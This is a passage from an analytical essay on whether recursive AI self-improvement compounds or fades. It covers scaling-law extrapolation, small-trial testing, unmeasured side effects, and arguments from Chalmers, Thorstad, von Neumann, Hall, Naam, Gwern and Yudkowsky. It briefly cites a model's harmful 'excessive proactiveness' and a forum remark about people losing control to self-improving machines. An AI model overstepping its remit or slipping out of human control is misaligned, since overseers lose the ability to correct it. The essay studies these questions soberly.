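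Extrapolating from such fits can go badly wrong. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI used them to conclude that the number of weights should grow much faster than the amount of data. Two years later, a team at DeepMind found that the two should grow at the same rate, which meant that companies had been training their models on too little text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two rules are about equally efficient in the range the OpenAI team tested and differ in efficiency beyond it, so no test inside that range would have exposed the mistake.

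In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that small trials deserve a better reputation. Small models are very sensitive to their *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate, and researchers seldom search long enough for good ones. When the team tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no usable scaling law. With 64 a rough one appeared, and with 256 it was accurate, even though the smallest models had only 4 million weights. Such searches are feasible because one run at a billion weights takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million.

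Lourie and colleagues tested the method on an old question about where in the network to put normalization, a step that keeps the numbers passing through the network in a manageable range. The field took almost three years to settle the question. They reached the same answer with small models, using about as much compute as a handful of billion-weight runs.

They also found that as systems grew from 4 million to 134 million weights, the share of settings that came close to the best result rose from 8% to 28%, and the number of settings that effectively mattered dropped towards one. In this respect, larger systems were less complex, because a designer had fewer things to get right. The finding covers only pre-training loss, and post-training may well behave differently.

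However, the fitted curves were reliable only near the data. Estimates of E varied wildly when the team fitted the same law to separate samples of small models, and E determines which design wins at large sizes. Depending on how the team handled E, the losing design for normalization either stayed behind or eventually overtook the winner. The team used judgement to choose between the two, considering how hard each design had been to tune. Small trials therefore greatly reduce the foresight a designer needs, but the designer still needs some to know how far to trust the results.

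The method also works less well when the training data change. Models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data, so loss can be used to predict abilities, but this no longer holds when the data differ. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text to test how well small models predict the best collection for a large one. Ranking collections by the performance of models with 150 million weights identified the better of two collections for a billion-weight model about 80% of the time. Eight ways of fitting scaling laws did no better than this simple ranking for the same computing power.

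The average hides big differences between tests. The team could forecast results on one set of easy science questions with a hundred-thousandth of the computing power, but its forecasts on another test were close to guesswork until the large models were partly trained. *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests this is partly because rankings flip more easily when a test is noisy or the scores are close together. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes failures unrelated to noise, in which models get worse at a task as they grow, or improve and then decline. It also cites an estimate that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

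Even a modest increase in model size can reverse a result. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) is about how often to repeat a small body of text during training. Repeating text derived from Wikipedia 36 times worked better than 24 for a model with 35 million weights, but 24 was clearly better for a model with 80 million.

The most damaging mistake would be to discard an idea that pays off only at scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM network. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power to reach a modest level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By extrapolation, the gap was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017's large models. Most other improvements they tested gave the same modest benefit at every size. In their reconstruction of progress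 up to 2023, the transformer and the corrected rule for data account for 88% of the gains, measured on a logarithmic scale. A self-improving AI that kept only changes that looked impressive in five-minute trials would undervalue both.

But improvements found in small trials often work at larger scale. Karpathy applied the agent's 20 improvements to a larger model, and Kahn reports that it trained 11% faster. Karpathy expects laboratories to work this way, with many agents tuning small models and promoting the best ideas to larger ones. Most ideas would then fail on the small models, where tests take less compute.

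### What tests miss

Small tests can't answer some questions. A company may have to build a new design at full size to learn how it behaves at that size, which is slow. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. At nine months a run, a designer who had to wait for each result before planning the next run would get four results in three years. More computing power would let the designer test more ideas at the same time, but each result would take just as long.

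A more serious gap is that tests can't reject a change for harm they don't measure. Willison describes an agent that made 20-year-old software 53% faster on its benchmarks, and gives much of the credit to the project's 974 automatic tests. Those tests covered most of what had to stay right, so the agent could try almost anything and let the tests reject the failures. No set of tests covers a general-purpose AI model that well. People may notice a property only once it has gone wrong, as happened with the K3 model's excessive proactiveness.

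In the directed-step model, suppose each accepted change improves the measured properties and shifts the unmeasured ones by a distance s in a random direction. After T changes, the unmeasured properties have drifted by about s√T, so a hundred changes produce ten times the drift of one, even though each change looked fine when tested. The harm can grow faster, in proportion to T, if changes raise the measured score by sacrificing something that nobody measures.

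Better tests help, but somebody has to foresee what could go wrong to think of them, and that is the part of foresight that testing cannot replace.

### Modular design

Engineers can also limit side effects by building systems in which a change can't reach very far. Suppose a designer understands 25 of 10,000 properties, and every step nudges each property it can reach by a random amount. If a step can reach all 10,000, it does more harm than good once the nudges exceed 5% of each property's distance from its best value. If the system is divided into modules of 100 properties and the step stays inside one of them, the designer can tolerate nudges of up to 50% of that distance.

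Modules protect against side effects, but they don't change the gain from the useful part of the step, which still depends on the share of the whole system that the designer understands. Biologists have found something similar for blind changes. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) summarizes Welch and Waxman's result that modularity speeds up adaptation when a single trait is badly off, but can slow it when all traits are equally off, and that it does not remove the "cost of complexity".

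The recipe for an AI model seems to be only partly modular. Gundlach and colleagues measured several well-known improvements one at a time and then all together. If the improvements had been independent, their separate gains would have multiplied to 21.7 times the efficiency of the old LSTM. Together they gave 7.9 times. The improvements still helped when combined, but their effects overlapped, and someone who had tested each alone would have expected nearly three times the benefit. This overlap is mild compared with Fisher's model, in which side effects can turn a gain into a loss. But the study measured only efficiency, on small models, and the interactions that trouble designers in post-training mostly involve several abilities at once.

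Modularity can also limit performance. Engineers often make a system perform better by letting its parts share work, but each shared part adds another route for side effects. A self-improver could stay modular to remain understandable and accept a somewhat weaker successor, though competing companies might not allow it to.

### Does self-modification run out of data?

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, doubts that a system can improve its foresight very far by working on itself. He was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written that intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the system's *recalcitrance*, its resistance to improvement. If effort rises with intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Benthall pointed out that recalcitrance might rise with intelligence too. If both rise in a straight line,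 the rate becomes

dI/dt = (a₁I + b₁) / (a₂I + b₂)

As I grows, this settles at a₁/a₂, a constant. Intelligence keeps growing, but at a steady pace and without an explosion.

To see whether recalcitrance really rises, he looked at prediction, which any self-improver needs. He treated the predictor as an ideal statistical reasoner, which starts with some expectations (the *prior*) and updates them as data come in. Such a reasoner can get better in four ways:

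- It can calculate its updates more accurately, but only until they are perfect.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start with a better prior, but it has no intelligent way to choose one, because any reason for preferring a prior would have to come from data.
- It can get better data, which has no fixed limit, but which it must collect from the world.

So a system that only rewrites itself eventually runs out of things to improve, and after that its foresight depends on hardware and data. Benthall concluded that people worried about AI would do better to focus on who controls these resources, though he wrote that his argument was not decisive.

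The argument is sound within its scope, but a limit matters only to a system near it. The argument doesn't establish how close today's systems are to perfect calculation or to the fastest possible program for their hardware, and they may be able to improve a great deal before reaching either. The point about priors is also weaker for a series of systems than for a single one. A self-improver can't choose its own starting assumptions, but it can use what it has learned to choose better ones for its successor. People do this when they use the results of old experiments to design a new network.

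Benthall's point about data holds up best, though in research on AI models the dependence he saw on the outside world becomes largely a dependence on hardware. The data a self-improver most needs are the results of experiments on AI models, which it can produce itself if it has the computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accordingly treats computing power for experiments and data for training as two separate possible bottlenecks.

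If careful thought can replace experiments, a self-improving AI can get by with little hardware. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this by estimating the *elasticity of substitution* between research staff and computing power from four AI companies' spending between 2014 and 2024. Above 1, more of one can largely make up for a lack of the other, and below 1 the scarcer one limits progress. When they counted computing power in the ordinary way, the estimate was about 2.6. When they counted how many experiments near the size of the leading models a company could afford, it was about zero, which would mean that extra thinking without extra experiments achieves nothing.

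Whitfill and Wu had only 27 data points and guessed at many of the figures, so neither number deserves much trust. The contrast is still useful because the two calculations differ mainly in whether researchers need large experiments or can learn what they need from small ones. The second calculation includes a term for the number of small experiments that could be run with the compute for one large experiment, if the small ones were accurate enough to replace it. Trials at 34 million weights use about a thousandth as much compute as trials at a billion, so a designer who could rely on them could run about a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same machines. Whitfill and Wu hold the term constant because they assume that AI systems extrapolate no better than people do. A self-improver that got better at extrapolating with each version would keep loosening the limit without adding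 processors.

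## Test whether a better designer gains enough design ability

If each version of a self-improver judges changes better than the last, each should build a better successor. The size of the improvement depends on how much a gain in intelligence increases design ability. Chalmers's proportionality thesis, from the 2010 article *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, is the assumption that design ability grows in proportion to intelligence.

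### From AI to AI++

The article turns Good's prediction into an argument with three premises. Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2012), a reply to 26 commentaries, restates them roughly like this:

1. There will be AI, a machine at the human level.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, a machine above the human level.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, a machine as far beyond the smartest people as people are beyond a mouse.

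Chalmers expects AI within centuries and each further stage within decades of the one before. He qualifies all three premises with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a catastrophe, a shortage of resources or a lack of interest.

Chalmers's step from AI to AI+ requires only a method of building AI that people can extend a little past the human level. His argument for the step from AI+ to AI++, which takes many rounds of design, depends on the proportionality thesis. In the 2010 wording, a gain in intelligence, or at least one of the right kind, always brings "proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". In the 2012 wording, an increase of δ in intelligence among systems of a certain class yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

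Suppose that people, whose design ability is at level 1, build a system at level 1.1. If each designer can build a system 10% above its own level, the second system is at 1.21 and the tenth is at about 2.6. If each designer can add only 0.1, as in the 2012 wording, the second is at 1.2 and the tenth is at 2. Both series grow without limit, but the gap between them keeps widening.

The 2012 wording is better to test because it refers to what the designer produces. A designer's skill could rise by 10% while the next system became 20% harder to improve. "Capacity to design" would then have grown in proportion, in one natural sense, but the next successor would still be a smaller improvement than the last one.

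Neither wording gives a timescale. If each version is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence doubles in 8 versions and grows a thousandfold in 73. The thousandfold growth takes about six years if a new version arrives every month and 73 years if one arrives every year.

### "Better" and "better in proportion"

Chalmers named three ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, returns might diminish, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers.

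His example of diminishing returns starts with a 10% increase in intelligence that yields only 5% at the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Multiplying the gains together gives

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

Every version in this series is more intelligent than the one that designed it. The series never ends, but no version is more than about 21% more intelligent than the first, and most of that gain has occurred by the fourth version.

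How quickly the gains shrink makes an enormous difference. The table starts with a 10% gain each time:

| Each gain, compared with the one before | Where the series ends, if it starts at 1 |
|---|---|
| Half as large | 1.21 |
| 90% as large | 2.65 |
| 99% as large | About 17,000 |
| The same | No limit |

"Returns will diminish" is a weak objection unless someone says how fast. If each gain is 90% of the last, the system still reaches twice its starting level by the twelfth version. If each gain is 99% of the last, there is still a ceiling, but the system takes hundreds of versions to get near it.

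The computer scientist Drew McDermott, one of the 26 commentators, objected that a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, because they require each system to exceed its creator by at least some fixed amount δ. That is logically correct, but if real gains shrink this way, they eventually fall below δ, and the premise that there will always be a next system is false. Chalmers accepted that someone could question that premise, but said that McDermott's formal point gave no reason to.

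People often read "improves" as "improves in proportion". Good did this in 1965, when he argued that if machines can design better machines, an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Machines design better machines in every row of the table, but that alone does not guarantee an explosion. Chalmers illustrated the gap with a parody, after a teacher in one of his audiences suggested that what is true of designing AI may also be true of teaching people. He rewrote Good's argument about a "superteacher" who surpasses all existing teachers. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers thought the comparison worth taking seriously. One teacher may be 10% better than another without producing pupils who teach 10% better, and the limits of the brain may shrink the gains further. He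 added that a defender could argue that designing AI is different.

The result also depends on how we measure "10% more intelligent". One measure is how accurately a designer judges which ideas will work. Suppose a designer is right 77% of the time, about as often as the specially trained forecasting models. If 1% of ideas work and it tests only the ones it judges promising, it needs about 31 experiments per success. Raising its accuracy by a tenth, to about 85%, cuts that to 19, so it finds 62% more improvements with the same number of experiments. But if the next system is harder to improve, and only 0.6% of ideas work, the better designer again needs about 31 experiments per success and finds improvements no faster than before.

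### Turing and the average person

Chalmers gave only brief direct evidence for the thesis. He wrote in 2010 that, if anything, a 10% increase in the relevant abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs that raised the next generation's abilities by much more than 10%. He argued that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance.

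The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), calls this the observational argument and finds two faults with it. First, it is local, because it samples a single point in the history of computing. Sceptics accept that the thesis held at some points but deny that it keeps holding through a long series of improvements. Second, Turing's time was an especially favourable point to sample, since nobody had yet made the easy discoveries or run into the bottlenecks.

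The other fault is a shift from intelligence to design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers anticipated part of this and noted that the argument would work as well with another ability in place of intelligence. But when Thorstad replaces intelligence with design ability throughout, the example no longer works. Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything. It's also hard to see why we should call the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person small, when the best evidence of its size is what Turing designed.

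I think both objections succeed against the example.

A comparison between species avoids the second one. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, in *Self-improving AI* (2007), points out that people and chimpanzees have almost the same genes, yet there are only about 100,000 chimpanzees, while people live everywhere on Earth. Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than ours, but their technology stayed essentially the same for 100,000 years. A small biological change can evidently make a huge difference to what a species invents. But this evidence is local too, and the Neanderthal example is a reason not to treat any one physical quantity as a measure of inventiveness.

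Chalmers had other support for the later steps. He thought it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to the limits of possible intelligence. He also expected intelligent designers to find very different designs, where a simpler process could only make small improvements to the designs it already had. Even if better designs ran out, faster systems and more of them could still add a great deal of capability. A being that did the Manhattan Project's five years of work in a second would be far beyond us. These are good reasons to think that much more capable systems are possible, but they give little indication of how much each system would add to the next.

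Chalmers admitted that he had no knockdown argument for AI++, and said that the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis. He called it a "mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had focused on the thesis.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad takes the singularity hypothesis to mean that the intelligence of self-improving systems will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that this claim needs extraordinary evidence because fast growth so often stops. For example, world population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model predicted it would reach infinity in 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

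Thorstad's most important reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. Drug companies won approval for more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but for fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by 2014 a doubling took eighteen times as much research effort as in 1971. Thorstad compares this to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. A better designer would still face the shortage of easy ideas.

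A commenter on *Summary*, a digest of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that AI systems' research output could grow faster than the difficulty of the research. Progress would then accelerate even though each doubling of intelligence was harder than the last.

The eighteenfold rise in chip research effort over some 21 doublings means that each doubling needed about 14% more effort than the one before. If AI followed the same pattern, a self-improver would keep up its pace as long as each doubling of its capability raised its research output by at least 14%, which is much less than a proportionate increase. But AI research may be getting harder faster than chip research did, and more research output is only useful if there is enough computing power to test the ideas.

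The same figures undermine Bostrom's argument that improvement gets easier as systems become more capable. Bostrom supposed that roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months. Each doubling would then halve the effort needed for a further unit of improvement. Thorstad answers that the effort was far from constant.

Two more of his reasons are bottlenecks and physical limits. A process can go no faster than its slowest part allows, so one bottleneck is enough to hold up the rest. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom and are hard to keep cool, and new chip factories cost billions. These obstacles limit how fast and how far growth can go, but we can't tell from them whether the slowdown comes after two more doublings or after twenty.

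Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the quantities engineers have been improving. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance.

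That is good evidence against equating hardware with intelligence. It is weaker evidence about design ability, because the shape of such a curve depends on the scale. Chess ratings are defined on a logarithmic scale, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much, so a steady gain in rating points is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Neither rating points nor odds of winning measure how good a system is at designing its successor.

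In the forum discussion, one participant asked why an intelligence explosion would need to be "sustained" for more than a few days, since people would lose control of events once machines had surpassed them. The answer was that brief acceleration produces something like population growth, which is impressive but not a break in history. The two sides had different thresholds in mind. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. If each gain is 90% of the last, a self-improver falls far short of a thousandfold increase but still more than doubles.

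Thorstad objected to defenders who retreat to a "weak" singularity hypothesis, without acceleration or intelligence far beyond ours, in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an episode of the podcast Into AI Safety recorded in October 2025. He regards the weak hypothesis as a new claim that needs its own argument, though he granted that other researchers had built models that count against his view. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a middle position. Its abstract calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but treats as credible the possibility that self-improvement could change AI systems' capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety. Thorstad's evidence is compatible with that position, because it puts the burden of proof on anyone who predicts a long run of proportionate gains but does not rule out a short one.

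### Von Neumann's critical size

Even if design ability is proportional to intelligence, intelligence won't grow unless designers can build machines smarter than they are. If people at level 1 could only build a machine at level 0.9, and that machine could only build one at 0.81, design ability would be falling in exact proportion to intelligence. Some thinkers have therefore looked for a threshold above which a system can build something better than itself.

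In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), a book based on lectures from 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann began with two statements that seem obvious but contradict each other. Living things can produce descendants more complicated than themselves, or evolution could not have happened. Yet a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. A machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of it, plus instructions for building it, so each generation should be simpler than the last.

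He concluded that both are true, at different sizes. Machines with fewer than some critical number of parts can only build simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves, and the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". He guessed that the critical number was in the millions for machines made from about one or two dozen simple kinds of parts.

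He used *complication* to mean something close to ability, namely how involved a thing's purposeful operations are, regardless of its structure. He admitted that nobody knew how to define or measure it, and compared it to energy and entropy, which physicists could define only after long study of simple cases.

To show that a machine need not build something simpler, he described one with three parts:

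- A builds any machine from a description of it.
- B copies any description.
- C controls the other two. It has B make two copies of the description, has A use up one copy to build the machine, and then attaches the other copy to the new machine and sets it free.

This machine reproduces when it receives a description of itself. If the description also includes an extra device, the new machine has that device and everything its parent had.

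However, somebody other than the parent had to write the device's description and foresee that the device would work. Von Neumann noted that, on any reasonable view, a description is as complex as the machine it describes, so all the new complexity existed before the parent started building. His construction removes an objection to machines that build more complex machines, but it doesn't reduce the work of designing them.

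Igor Aleksander, another of Chalmers's commentators, thought that designing a system more intelligent than humans would require complete knowledge of ourselves. Chalmers replied that artificial evolution and machine learning might produce such a system without that knowledge. Modern training largely supports him, since engineers routinely produce systems that they could never have specified part by part.

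*The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* later made the threshold precise for some formal systems. It assigns each system a "generation rank" and proves that in most cases the rank falls irreversibly from parent to descendant. A system can avoid this decline if and only if its rank reaches a certain threshold. A threshold determines whether growth can start, but not how fast it proceeds. A system just past one might gain 10% per version or a millionth of a per cent.

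### Why AM and Eurisko ran out of steam

Hall's paper asks whether learning has a threshold of the same kind. He calls a system *universal* if it can improve itself without limit. Many AI researchers thought no such system could exist, and called belief in one the *bootstrap fallacy*. Over decades, they had seen one learning program after another improve for a while and then get stuck at a disappointingly low level.

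The best-known cases are AM and Eurisko, both by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. AM, from the 1970s, started with elementary ideas about sets and searched for interesting new concepts by altering the definitions of old ones. It rediscovered the natural numbers and the primes, but then stopped making discoveries. Lenat and John Seely Brown explained why in 1983. AM stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp, which is so close to mathematics that a small edit to a short definition often produces another meaningful concept. As the definitions got longer, more of the edits produced nonsense. Eurisko could also revise its own search rules, but its progress stalled too.

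This is the cost of complexity again, in a program that had some foresight. Suppose a definition takes one of ten options at each step. There are then a thousand three-step definitions and a million six-step ones. Search rules that leave five options at each step cut those numbers to 125 and 15,625. To cut the six-step search to 125, the rules would have to leave only about 2.2 options at each step. If they improved by less than that, the program would still find new concepts more slowly than it did with three-step definitions.

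Hall gives two further arguments for the sceptics. The first is that no known animal improves its own intelligence without limit. Chimpanzees will never build a chimp-level AI, however long they work on it, and people don't experience runaway self-improvement either. The second is that every learner needs some bias about what to look for. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrow, and weakening it leaves the learner too much to search.

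Hall offers evolution as a counterexample. It also searches and builds, and it faces a larger space of possibilities with everything it adds. If it had stalled as AM did, it would have stopped at single cells. Since it did not, Hall infers that some technique keeps narrowing the search as complexity grows, and that programmers might be able to borrow it. The inference is reasonable, but evolution had billions of years, so it is a poor guide to how fast improvement can go.

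### A community without a ceiling

Hall finds an argument about science most persuasive. Every scientist has limited memory and a limited lifespan, and many become set in their ways, but the scientific community seems to have no such limits. It also gets stuck when everyone shares the same assumptions, but sooner or later a maverick breaks with them, as Alfred Wegener did with the theory of continental drift. The community can try many biases until one fits. Hall reasons that if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines, which could go on learning without limit.

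This is a good answer to the bootstrap fallacy. A system can escape the limits of its members, and AM's failure doesn't show that every self-improver must fail. But "no ceiling" is a claim about the very long run. Hall compares a universal mind to a growing animal that takes bigger bites as it grows, but could have eaten all the same food while small, given enough time.

Time was also at issue between Chalmers and the economist Robin Hanson, who had called the singularity argument's conclusion too weak to be interesting because existing trends would eventually produce vastly greater intelligence. One such trend is the rise in average IQ scores of about three points a decade. Chalmers answered that this comes to 90 points in 300 years, far less than the distance between a mouse and a person.

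Science has also needed ever more people and money to keep up its usual pace, as the figures for drugs, crops and chips show. Hall cites the exponential progress of science and technology as evidence of self-improvement, but much of that progress came from adding researchers. A self-improver can add copies of itself much faster than a society can train scientists, if it has the hardware.

Hall expected any takeoff to be slower than people feared. He thought human-level AI would need one of the world's ten or so largest supercomputers, and that the feedback could begin only once there were many AIs at the level of a research scientist. He also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". That forecast now looks wrong, since programming is one of the things language models do best.

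His point about communities has lasted better. He argued that science avoided getting stuck because its members disagreed, some of them stubbornly. Copies of one model are likely to agree too much, so a self-improving AI might have to deliberately train some of its researchers differently.

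## Work out whether gains in foresight compound or fade

Over many versions, the outcome depends on whether each gain is larger or smaller than the last. That depends on how fast the designer improves compared with how fast the work gets harder. The earliest attempts to quantify this used simple curves to describe the difficulty of the work.

### Naam's square and Felten's logarithm

The best-known pessimistic curve comes from Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist. He supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, which Naam called "not escape velocity". The independent writer Gwern Branwen quotes and attacks Naam's posts in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

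The 70% seems to come from assuming that a designer at level 1 can build a mind at level 1. A designer at level 2 does twice as much work, which is enough to build a mind at level √2, about 1.41, or 70% of 2. But on this assumption the human team, at level 1, could not have built the level-2 AI.

In a follow-up post Naam used a better starting point, in which a designer at level 1 can build a mind at level 2. If each designer's work is proportional to its intelligence I, a simple rule that fits this description is

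I(next) = 2√I

The series runs 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and approaches 4. The AI at level 2 now builds a successor 41% better than itself, but the series still has a ceiling. If difficulty grows as the cube, the ceiling drops to 2.83. Intelligence doubles with every version only if difficulty grows linearly. Naam concluded that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway.

The ceiling depends on something easy to miss, though. In this rule every designer gets the same time and computing power and has to build its successor from nothing, while real engineers start from the design they already have. If earlier work carries over, the total work done so far is I², and the designer adds to it at a rate proportional to I:

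d(I²)/dt = kI, so dI/dt = k/2

Intelligence then rises linearly, without an upper limit, for as long as the work continues, even though difficulty still grows as the square of intelligence. If difficulty grows exponentially instead, which Naam also thought likely enough, growth slows to roughly the logarithm of time but never stops.

The computer scientist Edward Felten proposed a different curve in January 2018, on the blog of CITP, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Chess programs' ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the performance of the algorithms both grew exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, exponential gains in a designer's intelligence bring only linear gains in its designs. Felten wrote this as

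dI/dt = k log I

which makes intelligence at time T grow roughly as T log T. Going from T = 10 to T = 100 multiplies intelligence by 20, compared with 10 for a straight line. Felten found diminishing returns of this kind "very plausible" but did not claim to know.

Chess ratings are a treacherous guide here, because the rating scale is already logarithmic. Suppose I in Felten's formula is a rating, and let S = eᴵ be the strength that sets the odds of winning. The same formula then becomes

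dS/dt = kS log(log S)

and S grows faster than any exponential. So a history that is barely better than linear on one natural scale is better than exponential on another, and someone who wants to use the chess curve has to say which scale matters for designing a successor.

### Gwern's replies

Gwern's first answer to Naam is that an AI can copy itself. The copy is 100% as intelligent as the original and takes very few resources to make, so no self-improver has to accept a successor that is only 70% as intelligent. Copying therefore prevents the decline from one generation to the next, but it doesn't produce any improvement.

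The second answer is more important. Naam held resources fixed, but Gwern points out that the same curve also implies that each doubling takes more resources than the last. Under the rule above, a designer at level I needs I times the original budget to build a successor twice as good as itself, so the budget has to double with each version. After ten doublings it is about a thousand times the original, which a growing industry might fund, and after thirty it is about a billion times. Whether the rising budget limits progress depends on customer demand and electricity supply as much as on the difficulty of design.

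Gwern also objects to arguments that rely on hardness results from the theory of computation. Those results mostly concern exact answers to the worst cases as problems grow without limit, and they leave out how fast a given machine runs. For example, solving the travelling salesman problem exactly, which means finding the shortest route through a list of cities, can take impractically long. Yet programmers have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly, and for 1,904,711 cities they have found a route within 0.05% of the best possible. Chess and Go are hard in the same formal sense, but programs have beaten the best humans at both.

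Finally, Gwern argues that small advantages add up. A chess engine that should score 94% against the world champion in single games would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. The same arithmetic applies to design. Suppose a successor works only if the designer gets 100 decisions right. Raising the designer's accuracy from 98% to 99% raises the chance of success from 13% to 37%. But if the successor needs 200 right decisions, the chance at 99% is 13% again, so halving the error rate only offsets one doubling of complexity.

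Most of these replies address the view that diminishing returns will keep AI weak, and they rebut it well. For example, a human brain has 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and humans took over the planet even though each extra neuron presumably did less than the one before. But the replies do much less to show that the gains keep coming at the same rate.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Theorists had used it to argue that many other problems are hard. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI system's refutation of the hypothesis, with a machine-checked proof, which the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The same month, Anthropic published a refutation by one of its models in *A 2^o(n)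 Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

None of the arguments above relied on it. Naam's square and Felten's logarithm are guesses about designing minds, and no theorem about 3-SAT bears on either. Naam's exponential curve comes closest to relying on it, because one of his examples of exponential difficulty was solving the travelling salesman problem exactly. That example has lost some of its theoretical support, but another of his examples, simulating quantum systems, has not.

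The refutation illustrates a point on Gwern's list, that a proof of hardness may rest on a conjecture that turns out to be false. But the refutation may make little practical difference, because a running time of 2 to the power n/log₂ n, though less than exponential, still comes to about 10³⁰ steps with 1,000 variables.

### Returns on reinvested thinking

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) frames the general question in terms of investment. An AI can use its thinking to develop better algorithms or faster hardware, which let it think better, and then use that improved thinking to do the same again. Yudkowsky called the yield "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and asked whether it could stay high enough to keep the process going.

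His illustration was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of neutrons each neutron led to in the next round of fission. A chain reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor ran at k = 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes.

The reaction grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, from the decay of fission products, and without them k would have been below 1. If the prompt neutrons, which are released at the moment of fission, had given k = 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The return per round would have been the same, but growth would have been about a thousand times as fast because each round would have been much shorter.

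Yudkowsky set out three positions. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1, because linear gains in performance take exponentially more computing. Work w returns log(w), and reinvesting that gives log(w + log(w)). With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the series is 6.908, 6.9146, 6.9146, so reinvestment adds almost nothing. As with Naam's ceiling, this assumes a fixed stock of work, and a system that kept working would continue to gain very slowly. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy, and AI gradually raises the growth rate. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1.

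Yudkowsky favoured the third. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and people have made all their discoveries since then without being able to rebuild their own brains. An AI could use its discoveries to improve its brain as well as its tools. Yudkowsky admitted that the evolutionary comparison was a great oversimplification. Evolution is also a blind process, and further improvements may get harder at a quite different rate for a designer.

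Fermi could predict when his reactor would become self-sustaining because he understood uranium. Yudkowsky accepted that nobody understands thinking that well. He proposed the more modest project of having each side write down its curve of returns and check it against history. Recent forecasting models work roughly this way.

### The condition for foresight to compound

The most detailed of them is the AI Futures Model, which the forecasting group AI Futures released in December 2025. It measures AI capability by *effective compute*, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. The part of foresight is played by *research taste*, skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, which the model counts as value gained per experiment. Software efficiency S grows according to

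dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput is how many experiments the company completes, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. With constant research effort, efficiency rises by the same percentage every year if β is 0. If β is 1, it rises by the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage gain shrinks.

To see what foresight can do by itself, hold hardware and throughput fixed and let taste rise as S^m. The exponent m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of efficiency. Substituting this in gives

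dS/dt = c × S^(1−β+m)

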